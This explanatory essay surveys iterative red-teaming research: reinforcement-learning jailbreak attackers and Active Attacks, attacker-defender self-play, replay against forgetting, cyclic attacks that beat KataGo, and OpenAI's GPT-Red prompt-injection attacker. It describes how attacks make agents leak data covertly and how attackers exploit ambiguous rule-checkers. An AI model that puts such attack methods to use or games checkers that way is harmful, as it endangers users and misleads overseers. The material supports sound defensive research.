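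For comparison, Ge and colleagues tried GCG, a program that adds a string of ungrammatical text to a harmful request. Its attacks got the most harmful answers of any method in the first round, then lost much of their effect after a single update. The researchers think the model could easily recognise the odd text, which was always in the same place. This fits the results on single jailbreaks, where narrow tactics with a recognisable form quickly stopped working.

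None of this shows that updating the target made the attacks more varied, because there was no comparison with a fixed target. The attacker also had little opportunity to invent new tactics, since its task was to imitate earlier successes, usually with the same subject and style.

### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, tested more directly how updating the target model affects the variety of attacks. They trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. It writes a prompt, the target answers, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. This estimate is the reward, and training makes high-reward prompts more likely.

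The attacker learns only from prompts it has tried. Once it finds a kind of attack that works, training makes it write more of that kind and fewer of all others, so it becomes less and less likely to find a second kind. The reward is no higher for the first version of a new attack than for the hundredth version of the same one.

The standard remedies help only partly. One is a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones. Another is a training method called a GFlowNet, which aims to make the attacker write each prompt with a probability that reflects its reward, instead of always chasing the highest reward. The ideal attacker would then write prompt *x* with probability

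*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β),

where *p*₀ is the probability under a reference model that keeps the prompts natural, *r* is the expected reward, and β (0.1 in the experiments) controls how strongly the reward counts.

Even this ideal attacker can be repetitive. Suppose the reference model writes questions of kind A 100 times as often as questions of kind B, and both earn a reward of 0.9. The attacker will also write A 100 times as often as B. Now suppose retraining reduces A's reward to 0.1. A's weight falls by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, and B becomes about 30 times as common as A. Retraining can therefore change what the attacker writes without the developer instructing it to be more creative.

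Real attackers do worse than the ideal. Yun and colleagues print six prompts from each method. The six from a GFlowNet attacker were all about finding out where someone is, worded differently each time. The six from the attacker with the novelty bonus were all questions about weaknesses in computer networks. The simplest method, REINFORCE, produced nearly the same question six times.

### The Active Attacks algorithm

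The method adds periodic updates of the target to an existing attack program. The main experiments used a GFlowNet attacker with 1.5 billion parameters and ran as follows:

1. At each training step, the attacker writes a batch of short prompts, the target answers them, and the classifier scores the answers.
2. The program saves the prompts and their rewards in a temporary store, which it uses to train the attacker. It also copies the successful prompts into a permanent store.
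3. After every 1,000 steps, the target writes a refusal to each prompt in the permanent store, following an instruction to refuse. The researchers then fine-tune the target on these prompts and refusals.
4. They reset the attacker to its initial version and empty the temporary store.
5. The new attacker starts on the updated target. The whole process lasts 5,000 steps, with four updates along the way.

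The attacker is reset to its initial version after an update because, by the end of a round, it writes little except the kind of prompt that has just stopped working. Without the reset, it would get almost no reward from the new target and so have almost nothing to learn from. The initial version is less skilled but still writes about many subjects. The temporary store must also be cleared, since its rewards come from the old target and would steer the new attacker back to attacks that no longer work.

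The permanent store keeps what each attacker found before its reset. At the end, the researchers train one more attacker to imitate the whole collection, so that it can write every kind of attack found. They use 1,024 of its prompts to produce the final defence. This avoids relying on the target updated four times, whose training depended on the order in which attacks were found.

### More subjects, though not necessarily more tactics

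Software for comparing sentences can rate two questions as quite different when they are about the same thing. Yun and colleagues therefore also sorted prompts into eleven categories of harm, plus one for harmless prompts, and measured how often two prompts fell into different categories. An attacker scores 0 if all its prompts fall into one category and 0.83 if they are spread evenly over six.

Active Attacks did better on this measure than the other reinforcement-learning methods for all four targets, although the researchers report the scores only in a plot. Variety rose with every round and levelled off by the fifth. On the ordinary measure of sentence difference, the advantage was less clear. With a different harm classifier, for example, Active Attacks scored 0.53 and the plain GFlowNet 0.47, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

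The experiment shows that updates pushed the attacker towards new categories of harm, which is close to Redwood's prediction but not quite the same. An attacker can ask plainly for something harmful in six categories without changing tactics, and it can also use many tactics within one category. The prompts were at most about 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which leaves little room for elaborate tactics. Better evidence on tactics comes from Liu and colleagues, who sorted attacks by tactic and found much less repetition against a changing defender.

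Some of the new "attacks" may also be classifier errors. One published example asks about the usual treatment for tetanus, and another asks for a plan to keep other people off a network. Both count as successes because the classifier has a category for specialised advice. An attacker pushed to find new attacks can find errors in the classifier as well as in the target model, just as human contractors can drift towards examples where the injury is doubtful.

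### Attacks on each other's defences

In a more practical test, Yun and colleagues examined whether the varied attacks make better training data. They fine-tuned models on each method's attacks and tested those models against the attacks of all the other methods. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over four target models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. PPO is another reinforcement-learning method.

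| Defence trained on attacks from | REINFORCE attacks | PPO attacks with novelty bonus | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one (original model) | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| REINFORCE | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Each defence works well against attacks from the method used to train it but often fails against attacks from other methods. Only the last defence in the table holds up against all of the attacks listed. The plain GFlowNet succeeded more often than Active Attacks against the original models. Active Attacks has an advantage only after models are trained on its prompts, which suggests that those prompts cover weaknesses the other methods missed.

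The paper's headline claim is a gain of more than 400-fold over the GFlowNet. This is the ratio of two success rates on the smallest target, where Active Attacks beat the GFlowNet's defence 31.28% of the time and the GFlowNet beat the Active Attacks defence 0.07% of the time. The ratio is very unstable because the second rate is so close to zero. The same calculation gives about 40 for one other target and has no finite answer for another, where the GFlowNet never succeeded. The 31% figure also varied by about 25 percentage points between three runs. The difference in the table, 28% against 0.2%, is a better summary.

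The data also helped models that had never been targets. The researchers collected attacks on the smallest model and used them to train nine others, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. These models resisted between 97% and 99% of the test attacks. When trained on the plain GFlowNet's data, eight of the nine resisted between 56% and 91%, and the ninth did about as well as with Active Attacks. A developer might therefore be able to run the compute-intensive loop on a small model and reuse the attacks to train others.

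These tests don't include an adaptive attack on the finished models, since no attacker got another 1,000 steps to train against them. The test prompts came from attackers trained against earlier targets. The intermediate targets faced fresh attackers, which kept finding new subjects until about the fifth round. It would be useful to know how often a sixth attacker succeeded.

The tests also leave out harmless requests that resemble attacks. Scores on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed after the safety training, so the model hadn't started to refuse everything. But if the training set contains refusals to questions about tetanus, the model may learn to refuse ordinary medical questions, and these general tests probably wouldn't show this.

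### The retraining interval

Yun and colleagues report only one interval, 1,000 steps. Since variety levelled off by the fifth round, they conclude that a few updates are enough. This shows how many rounds were useful at that interval, but not how best to divide 5,000 steps. Two rounds of 2,500 or twenty rounds of 250 might have worked better.

The best interval between model updates is probably somewhere in the middle. If rounds are too long, the attacker spends most of each one repeating itself, but if they are too short, an attacker that is reset each round has to start over before it gets good enough to find anything difficult. Human attackers keep their skills when the target changes, so the best interval could be shorter for them than for a program that resets.

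The rounds were also large. With batches of 128 prompts, 1,000 steps involve on the order of 100,000 attempts, compared with a few hundred examples in the schedules that Redwood might have used. The experiment supports updating the target a few times during a very large collection, but it doesn't show that small batches are best.

The researchers also didn't test the updates and the resets separately, so part of the gain may come from starting over. Restarting an attacker several times against a fixed target might produce some extra variety. But the updates likely matter, because a fixed target would still reward the same easy attacks, and the attacker would probably find those first each time. The method also improved attackers trained with REINFORCE or PPO, so the combination of updates and resets doesn't depend on GFlowNets.

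The extra training time isn't a strong reason to avoid more updates. In one run with the smallest target, training the attacker took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and the safety fine-tuning added 78 minutes, or 5.76%. If the four updates account for all 78 minutes, each took about 20 minutes. Twenty updates would then add about six and a half hours, or 29%, which is noticeable but manageable for an experiment on the update interval.

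### Both sides learning at once

Some researchers have dropped long rounds and have the attacker and defender learn together. The related-work section of *ACEA* (2026) lists five systems of this kind for safety training. Some use one model for both roles, as in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026). Others keep the roles separate so that learning to attack doesn't interfere with learning to defend. In *MAGIC* (2026), each of two models stays frozen while the other trains. OpenAI's GPT-Red uses several defenders at once, and Wallace reports that this made its attacks more diverse.

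Liu and colleagues, who trained one model in both roles, also give a theoretical reason to let both sides adapt. Suppose the defender's reward is the attacker's loss, and a plain refusal earns zero. If the two reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. Its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero, because it can always refuse. If some prompt gave it less than zero, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so they wouldn't be at equilibrium.

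The theorem does not show that training reaches the state it describes. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee does not cover prompts that fool the reward model. In practice, the researchers also add other rewards and ordinary training data, so the game they train on differs from the one in the theorem.

In the experiments, a defender trained on fixed attacks soon handled nearly all of them and had little left to learn, which may explain why it usually did worse on outside tests than one trained against a changing attacker. But the changing attacker didn't always produce a better defender. On the largest Qwen model, with ordinary conversations mixed into training, jailbreaks from the DAN collection succeeded 10.4% of the time after training on fixed attacks and 10.6% after training against the changing attacker.

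In the same comparison, the defender trained against a changing attacker also refused slightly more harmless requests. It answered 96.9% of those written to look suspicious, compared with 98.8% for the defender trained on fixed attacks. One Llama model answered only 53% of such requests when it couldn't reason privately before each move, compared with 94% for the full method, which also included ordinary conversations in training. Private reasoning had seemed to make little difference to how often attacks on the Qwen defender succeeded, but it may help other models distinguish harmless requests that look suspicious from real attacks.

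The adaptive attacks in this study don't show whether training against a changing opponent works better than training against a fixed one. Liu and colleagues ran three attack programs against their defenders and the original models, and the attacks' success rates were 31% lower on average against the defenders. They don't give results for the same programs against defenders trained on fixed attacks, so some or all of that drop might have come from additional safety training of any kind.

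### Cycling and forgetting

Training on only the newest attacks can make a model forget earlier fixes, and attacker and defender may then cycle through the same few tactics, as Kiela and colleagues warned. Cycling can also happen without forgetting, because a model that can't resist two tactics at once will cycle if it always concentrates on the newest one.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker knows tactics A and B and always uses whichever works better. The table shows how often each tactic succeeds after the defender retrains, first on only the newest attacks and then on a store of all past attacks.

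| Retrained after | A, newest only | B, newest only | A, with store | B, with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks yet | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Round 1 (A) | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Round 2 (B) | 60% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Round 3 | 5% | 60% | 8% | 8% |

Without the store, the attacker returns to A in round 3, and the cycle can repeat forever. A developer who tests each model only on the newest attacks will see attack success fall to 5% every time and may think the work is going well. With the store, neither tactic is worth using after round 2, so the attacker has to look for a third. The store is important to Redwood's argument because retraining pushes attackers towards new tactics only if the old ones stay blocked.

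An attacker trained only against the current defender may also forget how to use A while A isn't working. The defender could then become vulnerable to A again, and the developer would find out only when someone else tried it. The resets in Active Attacks offer some protection, because each new attacker starts with the original range of subjects. If an update had undone an earlier fix, the new attacker would tend to find the easy attack again, and that attack would go back into the store.

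A developer can check for both problems by saving every attacker and testing each new model against all of them. Saving only the prompts takes fewer resources, but it tests the model only against exact repeats of old attacks. Neither Ge and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues report testing against saved attackers, so it is unclear how often cycling happens in these systems. MART carried some risk of forgetting because the target trained each round on the newest attacks rather than on all the attacks so far, but its results on the fixed test sets still improved every round. Each batch of attacks imitated the previous one, so the new data probably included many examples similar to the old ones.

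### Choosing which old attacks to replay

The simplest remedy is cumulative training, which Active Attacks uses at each update. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) goes further by restarting the defender from its initial version each time and training it on all the data so far. Later training therefore cannot overwrite what the defender learned in an earlier round, though each attack still gets only a share of the training. Still, the researchers ran only two rounds, citing the risk of catastrophic forgetting in longer runs.

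Retraining on all stored examples gets slower as they accumulate. If the developer instead trains on a random sample of fixed size, each old tactic makes up a smaller share of the sample every round. Shirali and colleagues show theoretically how a rare tactic can survive indefinitely under these conditions.

Some newer methods therefore choose what to replay. *COPA* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, keeps a separate, limited store for each type of attack, so that a common type can't crowd out the rest. For each stored example, it measures the margin by which the model favours the safe response over the unsafe one, as a difference in log probability. It replays examples with smaller margins more often. With the simplest version of the formula, an example with a margin of 0 is about 20 times as likely to be replayed as one with a margin of 3. This resembles the boosting methods that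 have better theoretical guarantees.

This works only if the margins are kept up to date. If the model handled an attack well when the attack was stored but has since forgotten it, the old margin will give the attack a low priority even though the model needs to be trained on it again. Updating the margins takes computing time, but much less than training on every example.

*DACE* (2026) keeps a running record of how often each stored attack succeeds and mixes previously threatening attacks with new ones. It also removes some stored attacks during training, which saves space. But if it removes them because the model currently resists them, the model may later lose that resistance, and the store will no longer contain those attacks for retraining.

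## Go programs retrained against successive attacks

Storing old attacks can't protect a model from an attack that nobody has found yet. The board game Go is a good test of whether retraining against one attack after another eventually removes every weakness an attacker could find. Every game has a clear winner, so nobody has to label borderline cases, and programs can play thousands of games without human help. Go also looks fairly easy to defend, since the best programs play far better than people and an attacker can only place stones or pass. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put a Go program through nine rounds of attack and retraining. It learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but newly trained attackers still beat it.

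### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these attacks, learned mainly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Recent versions of KataGo play better than any human with about 64 visits.

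Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones. It had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's reply.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers next trained a new attacker against it, which exploited a weakness that was much harder to fix.

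This second attack is called the cyclic attack. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could easily save its stones, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, after training with 10% to 14% as much computation as KataGo (estimates of KataGo's training computation differ).

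The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public server. It beats KataGo only because it has learned to create a situation that KataGo misjudges.

Rings are very rare in normal play, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them. Its developer, David Wu, suspects that the network passes information around the ring, counts the same empty points several times, and therefore rates the group as safe. In one test, Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone. This barely affected the real state of the game but dramatically changed the evaluations of many KataGo versions.

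More search helps, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five.

### KataGo's own retraining

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions he had picked from the attacker's games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a KataGo that used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The attacker still used rings, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

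Wu kept adding positions, and Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions. The table gives the attackers' win rates at 4,096 visits, except for the 0%, which comes from games with less search.

| KataGo version | Earlier attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | – | 97% |
| May 2023 | 0% | 47% |
| December 2023 | Not given | 65% |
| May 2024 | 3% | 75% |

The 3% is the win rate of the attacker that had won 65% of games against the December version. Wu added positions from that attacker's games to the training data in February 2024, which nearly eliminated its wins. The new attacker then needed only 293 GPU-days of further training, starting from the May 2023 attacker.

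Wang and colleagues had thought that much more retraining might make attacks on KataGo require an impractical amount of compute. They roughly extrapolated that an attacker would need about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games against the May 2023 version. The May 2024 version had received 4.7 times as much training on the attack positions, yet an attacker trained with 3,671 GPU-days of compute won 75% of games against it. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions have different network designs and the win rates differ, but it gives little reason to expect that more of the same retraining would make attacks impractical.

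KataGo also trained very little on these positions. Even after Wu's additions, only a few tenths of a percent of training games began from them, because he didn't want to weaken KataGo in normal play.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Tseng and colleagues gave the attacks much more weight. They started from the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, and each round went like this:

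1. The defender trains on a mixture of games, 18% against the latest attacker and 82% against itself, until its win rate against the attacker levels off.
2. The attacker trains against a frozen copy of the new defender. It stops when it wins most games at a chosen level of search, or when the researchers decide that it has used enough computation.

Both sides continued from their previous versions. The last attacker served only to test the final defender.

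| Round | Defender, GPU-days | Attacker, GPU-days | Most search the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 visits |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. It also did well against all the earlier attackers, including the original one, so the defenders showed no sign of cycling between old weaknesses. The defender's training data happened to be large enough to keep the games from every round, which probably helped. Still, the defenders rarely won every game, which is odd given how badly the attackers play.

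The final defender lost about 3% of its training games against the eighth attacker, but did much worse against three attackers trained to beat it. One was the ninth in the series. The other two, named "atari" and "stall" after habits in their play, were trained without access to the earlier defenders.

| Attacker | Starting point | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
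| Ninth in the series | Eighth attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | Early, non-cyclic version of the original attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stall | Original cyclic attacker | 91% | 5% | – |

When the defender used 512 visits of search, the attackers searched slightly more, using 600. This difference doesn't explain their wins, because the atari attacker won 13% of games with no search.

Tseng and colleagues put the ninth attacker's compute at 26% of the defender's. The attacker's total includes the whole series of attackers, and the defender's includes KataGo's original training plus the earlier attackers. The atari attacker is a better guide to how much compute an outsider would need. It used about 1,400 GPU-days, or 5% of the defender's total. The stall attacker took 211 GPU-days on top of the original attacker's training.

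The nine rounds made the defender somewhat harder to beat. The atari and stall attackers both stopped improving before they could beat it at high search, whereas the original attacker had gone on to beat undefended KataGo at every search level tested. But the ninth attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, which shows that the defender still had weaknesses at high search that the other two attackers had failed to find.

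The defender probably learned very little in some of the later rounds. In rounds 5 to 8, the attackers trained only against defenders with little search, and three of the four did poorly against anything stronger. The eighth attacker was so weak that the defender was already winning about 97% of games against it at 300 visits when round 9 began. Retraining for 85 GPU-days did not change that figure. With very little search (8 visits), the defender's win rate did rise, from 49% to 74%. Fewer rounds with better-trained attackers might have been a better use of the same computation.

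The attacker trained against the December 2023 version of KataGo played no part in these rounds, so the defenders' results against it show how much they learned in general. They improved steadily against it over the first four rounds and then levelled off. This resembles the early gains followed by a plateau in the theory of dynamic benchmarks, though the weak attackers from round 5 on could also explain the plateau.

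We can't tell from the experiment whether updating the target between attacks was worthwhile, because it has no comparison with a fixed target. Tseng and colleagues could have trained several attackers from different starting points against the original KataGo, then retrained KataGo once on all their games. Those attackers might all have found the same ring, as we'd expect if attackers repeat whatever works, but nobody seems to have tried this.

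### Variations on one trick

All nine attackers in the series captured rings. They differed mainly in the group inside the ring, which was very large in round 2, small and at the edge of the attacker's own territory in rounds 4 to 6, and a small diamond by the end of round 9. These differences barely matter to a human player, who can defend against every version by capturing the inside group before the ring falls. Tseng and colleagues think that someone who knew how to beat one of these attackers would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

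The atari attacker had the best chance of finding an attack without a ring, because it started from a version that mostly didn't use them, but it still ended up with one. The ring includes pairs of stones that normally form a strong connection. The attacker threatens to separate one pair, and the defender protects that connection but loses the whole ring. KataGo's developer also called this a cyclic attack, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the research. The stall attacker passes on its first few moves and then also aims for a ring.

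The exception is the gift attack, which Tseng and colleagues found when attacking the December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back. The attacker has arranged the board so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules of Go forbid. This saves a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

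Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, and the same attacker then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version. The tactic may no longer work, but this test isn't strong enough to show that. Ring attacks also looked nearly solved each time until someone trained a new attacker, and Tseng and colleagues don't report training a new gift attacker. Their attacker for the May 2024 version started from one that already used rings, so it was unlikely to rediscover the gift attack.

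The defenders seem to have learned which kinds of ring are dangerous, and each new attacker found a kind they hadn't seen. Changing the shape inside a ring shouldn't have mattered much if they had learned to judge whether the ring was safe. Redwood had the same difficulty with broad tactics, because contractors could always find another way to imply an injury. "Capture a ring" covers far more positions than "make a small group with this shape and surround the ring", which is narrow enough to learn in a few GPU-days. Resisting the broader tactic requires a skill that the network lacks.

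The final defender didn't only memorise shapes, though. It lost just 5% of games to an attacker it hadn't trained against, the one trained on the December 2023 KataGo. By contrast, the ninth attacker won 66% of games against the December KataGo at 256 visits. Training against a series of attackers may therefore have generalised better than training on hand-picked positions, but the ninth attacker may also have been stronger than the one trained on the December KataGo.

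### Changing the network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. A ring can cover much of the board, so this design might be why KataGo misjudges it. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a vision transformer, whose layers can each relate distant parts of the board directly. The transformer learned only from its own games and reached the level of a strong professional, winning two of three games against professionals.

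The original attacker, which had never played the transformer program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one position on a small board, the transformer gave the losing side an 80% chance of winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring of stones lowered this estimate to 2%.

So convolution isn't the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the program's only opponent has the same blind spot and never exploits it. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. These networks have only 26 to 47 million parameters, less than a sixth the size of Redwood's classifier.

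*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al., 2024) reports that a network combining the two designs resisted a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. KataGo now supports transformers, but there don't seem to be any published tests of how well they withstand a newly trained attacker.

Tseng and colleagues published the final version of their paper in April 2025, and no later Go program seems to have passed the test that theirs failed. They still think robustness may be possible. Since a program needs little compute to learn to counter any fixed attack, training on a large enough collection of attacks might cover the whole family, but finding that many would require a method that uses much less compute. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, so that a program's only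 opponent isn't one with all the same blind spots.

### What carries over to language models

Testing a retrained defender only against attacks it has trained on probably overstates its robustness outside Go too. The final Go defender lost about 3% of games to the attacker it had trained on, but the next attacker in the series won 59%, even though the defender was using more search. Peng and colleagues saw a similar, smaller gap with altered jailbreaks, but they chose the alterations themselves, whereas the Go attackers could search for whichever attack worked.

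The relative speed of defense and attack looks similar too, since Anthropic can retrain a classifier much faster than people have found universal jailbreaks. In both cases, the developer's main problem is finding attacks before someone else does, and faster retraining does little to solve it.

Language models may not generalise as badly as KataGo. A person can learn to defend against rings from a single sentence of advice, and a language model can read advice too, while KataGo can't. A language model's wide range of training text may also include something like a new tactic, whereas rings were very rare in KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go. Attackers do seem to have more tactics available in those settings, but that doesn't show how well a language model that has learned to resist one version of a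 tactic will resist the others.

Language models can also refuse requests, a defence that KataGo lacks because it has to keep playing. A developer can make a filter stricter and accept that it will block more harmless requests. Retraining KataGo involved a similar trade-off, since the final defender lost 66% of ordinary games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, though it still played far better than any human.

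The Go attackers could also play as many games as they liked and look up the network's response to any position. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can limit requests and ban suspicious accounts, but not once it has released the model for anyone to download. Limits on access wouldn't stop people from copying a known attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied records of the attack on the May 2024 version and used it to beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The attack designed for the December version was harder to copy and took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

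Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the defender while the attacker is still learning, which would take Redwood's proposal for frequent retraining much further. The closest thing to a test in Go is the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. It trained against 17 successive versions between August and December 2023 and kept up with the changes, but none of those versions had trained on its games. A defender that learned from each day's losses would be much harder to beat, and nobody seems to have tried one in Go.

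## Large-scale attack and retraining at AI companies

In the Go experiments, finding new attacks took far more computation than learning to resist them. The largest AI companies can devote much more computation to both. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model that it trains to attack other models and keeps for internal use. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on them. Wallace, who also led the twenty-round experiment with human workers, reports that GPT-5.6 resists the great majority of GPT-Red's attacks. He doesn't report a test in which a new attacker trains against the finished defender, the kind of test that KataGo kept failing.

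### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red and the defenders it attacks train at the same time, an arrangement known as self-play. OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against GPT-5.5 and a suite of earlier models. The run used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model, and Wallace calls it the largest published reinforcement-learning run for safety. Liu and colleagues had also trained both sides together, but on models with at most 14 billion parameters.

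The scenarios are ordinary agent tasks, such as searching the web, reading email or fixing code. Each has one place where an outsider could plausibly insert something. An attack goes roughly like this:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and the place where it may insert material. A typical goal is to make the defender send out private data, which is simulated.
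2. GPT-Red sees a little of the context, usually the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It writes a draft, runs the defender on it, studies the result and revises.
3. It submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't control, and these earn nothing.
4. The defender meets the final version in the middle of its task and carries on.
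5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. The training program updates both models.

The defender has to finish the task because it could otherwise resist every injection by refusing to work.

Testing drafts makes a large difference. In an experiment with a frozen attacker, revising a draft after each reply worked better than writing the same number of unrelated drafts, and the advantage was clearest when the attacker had many tries. In one example, GPT-Red wrote a program to test its drafts, which ran several versions of an attack five times each, and then submitted a version that had worked every time. GPT-Red sometimes also sees everything the defender did and the probability the defender assigned to each token, which few outside attackers could see.

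The attackers in this project also produced doubtful examples, as Redwood's contractors had. Some training tasks use a program to check whether the defender has broken a rule, and attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules. In one case the rule banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace describes such tricks as common. A defender that trains on many of them may learn the quirks of the checking program instead of how to resist an attack.

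### Fixed and updated defenders

The defenders change throughout self-play, so the run has no separate rounds of the kind Redwood had in mind. Wallace doesn't say how many updates there were or compare different intervals between them, but he describes some smaller experiments that bear on whether updating helps. In most of these, the attacker tries to make a smaller GPT-5 model disobey an instruction from its developer.

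The attack success rate in one long run rose and dipped repeatedly as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Plain attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early in training, while some of the more complex strategies appeared only later. Redwood predicted this behaviour, and few other experiments have shown it so directly.

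OpenAI also trained attackers against fixed defenders. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained against, and they were more likely to settle on a few strategies. Liu and colleagues found the same thing when they sorted attacks by tactic, though Wallace gives no figures for his version of the finding.

In early self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker still tended to end up using a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was being updated. OpenAI got more variety by using many defenders at once, especially ones that were good at resisting different kinds of attacks.

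To see why this could work, suppose tactic A works on defenders 1 and 2, and tactic B works only on defender 3. An attacker that faces only defender 1 can use A for as long as it works. If the attacker is equally likely to face any of the three, A fails a third of the time, so it can do better by learning B and finding out which defender it is facing. In one early run, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders learned to tailor its attacks to each, and an attack that worked on one often failed on the others.

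None of those nine defenders changed during the run, so the variety came from the different targets, not from retraining. A developer could try the same thing by having human red-teamers attack several classifiers, each trained on different data. This would be much easier to organise than daily retraining but probably wouldn't replace it, since a tactic that beats all the classifiers would keep working until one of them was retrained to resist it.

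OpenAI also compared three kinds of attacker while the defender kept training. Two were frozen models, one of which could test its drafts, and the third learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when it trained against the attacker that was learning. This supports letting the attacker adapt over a long period, but it doesn't test the effect of updating the defender, because it was changing in all three cases.

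The attackers also seemed to stay able to exploit old weaknesses. OpenAI saved versions of both sides during a run and played them against each other. Later attackers were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every saved defender, including old ones. This makes cycling less of a concern, since an attacker that keeps its old skills would exploit the defender if it became vulnerable to an old tactic again.

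### GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with support from AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in the competition's main waves and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without the agent's final answer revealing it.

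Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models stayed the same throughout, and successes against each rose roughly in line with attempts. Workers in the twenty-round experiment also succeeded at a steady rate against a fixed target. Some of the successes against the 13 models probably came from reused attacks, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates and found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

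OpenAI built its own copy of the scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports in its GPT-Red announcement that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% is probably a success rate per submitted attack, not the share of scenarios that people could break with unlimited time. The paper describes the measure as an average attack success rate, and says that a single attack from GPT-5.5, written without any testing, did about as well as people. In the competition itself, 12.8% of the attacks that people submitted for judging succeeded, averaged over all the models. GPT-Red's 84% comes after it has tested and revised its drafts. People could also test an attack before submitting it, but few would have kept testing for as long as a program does. Wallace cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

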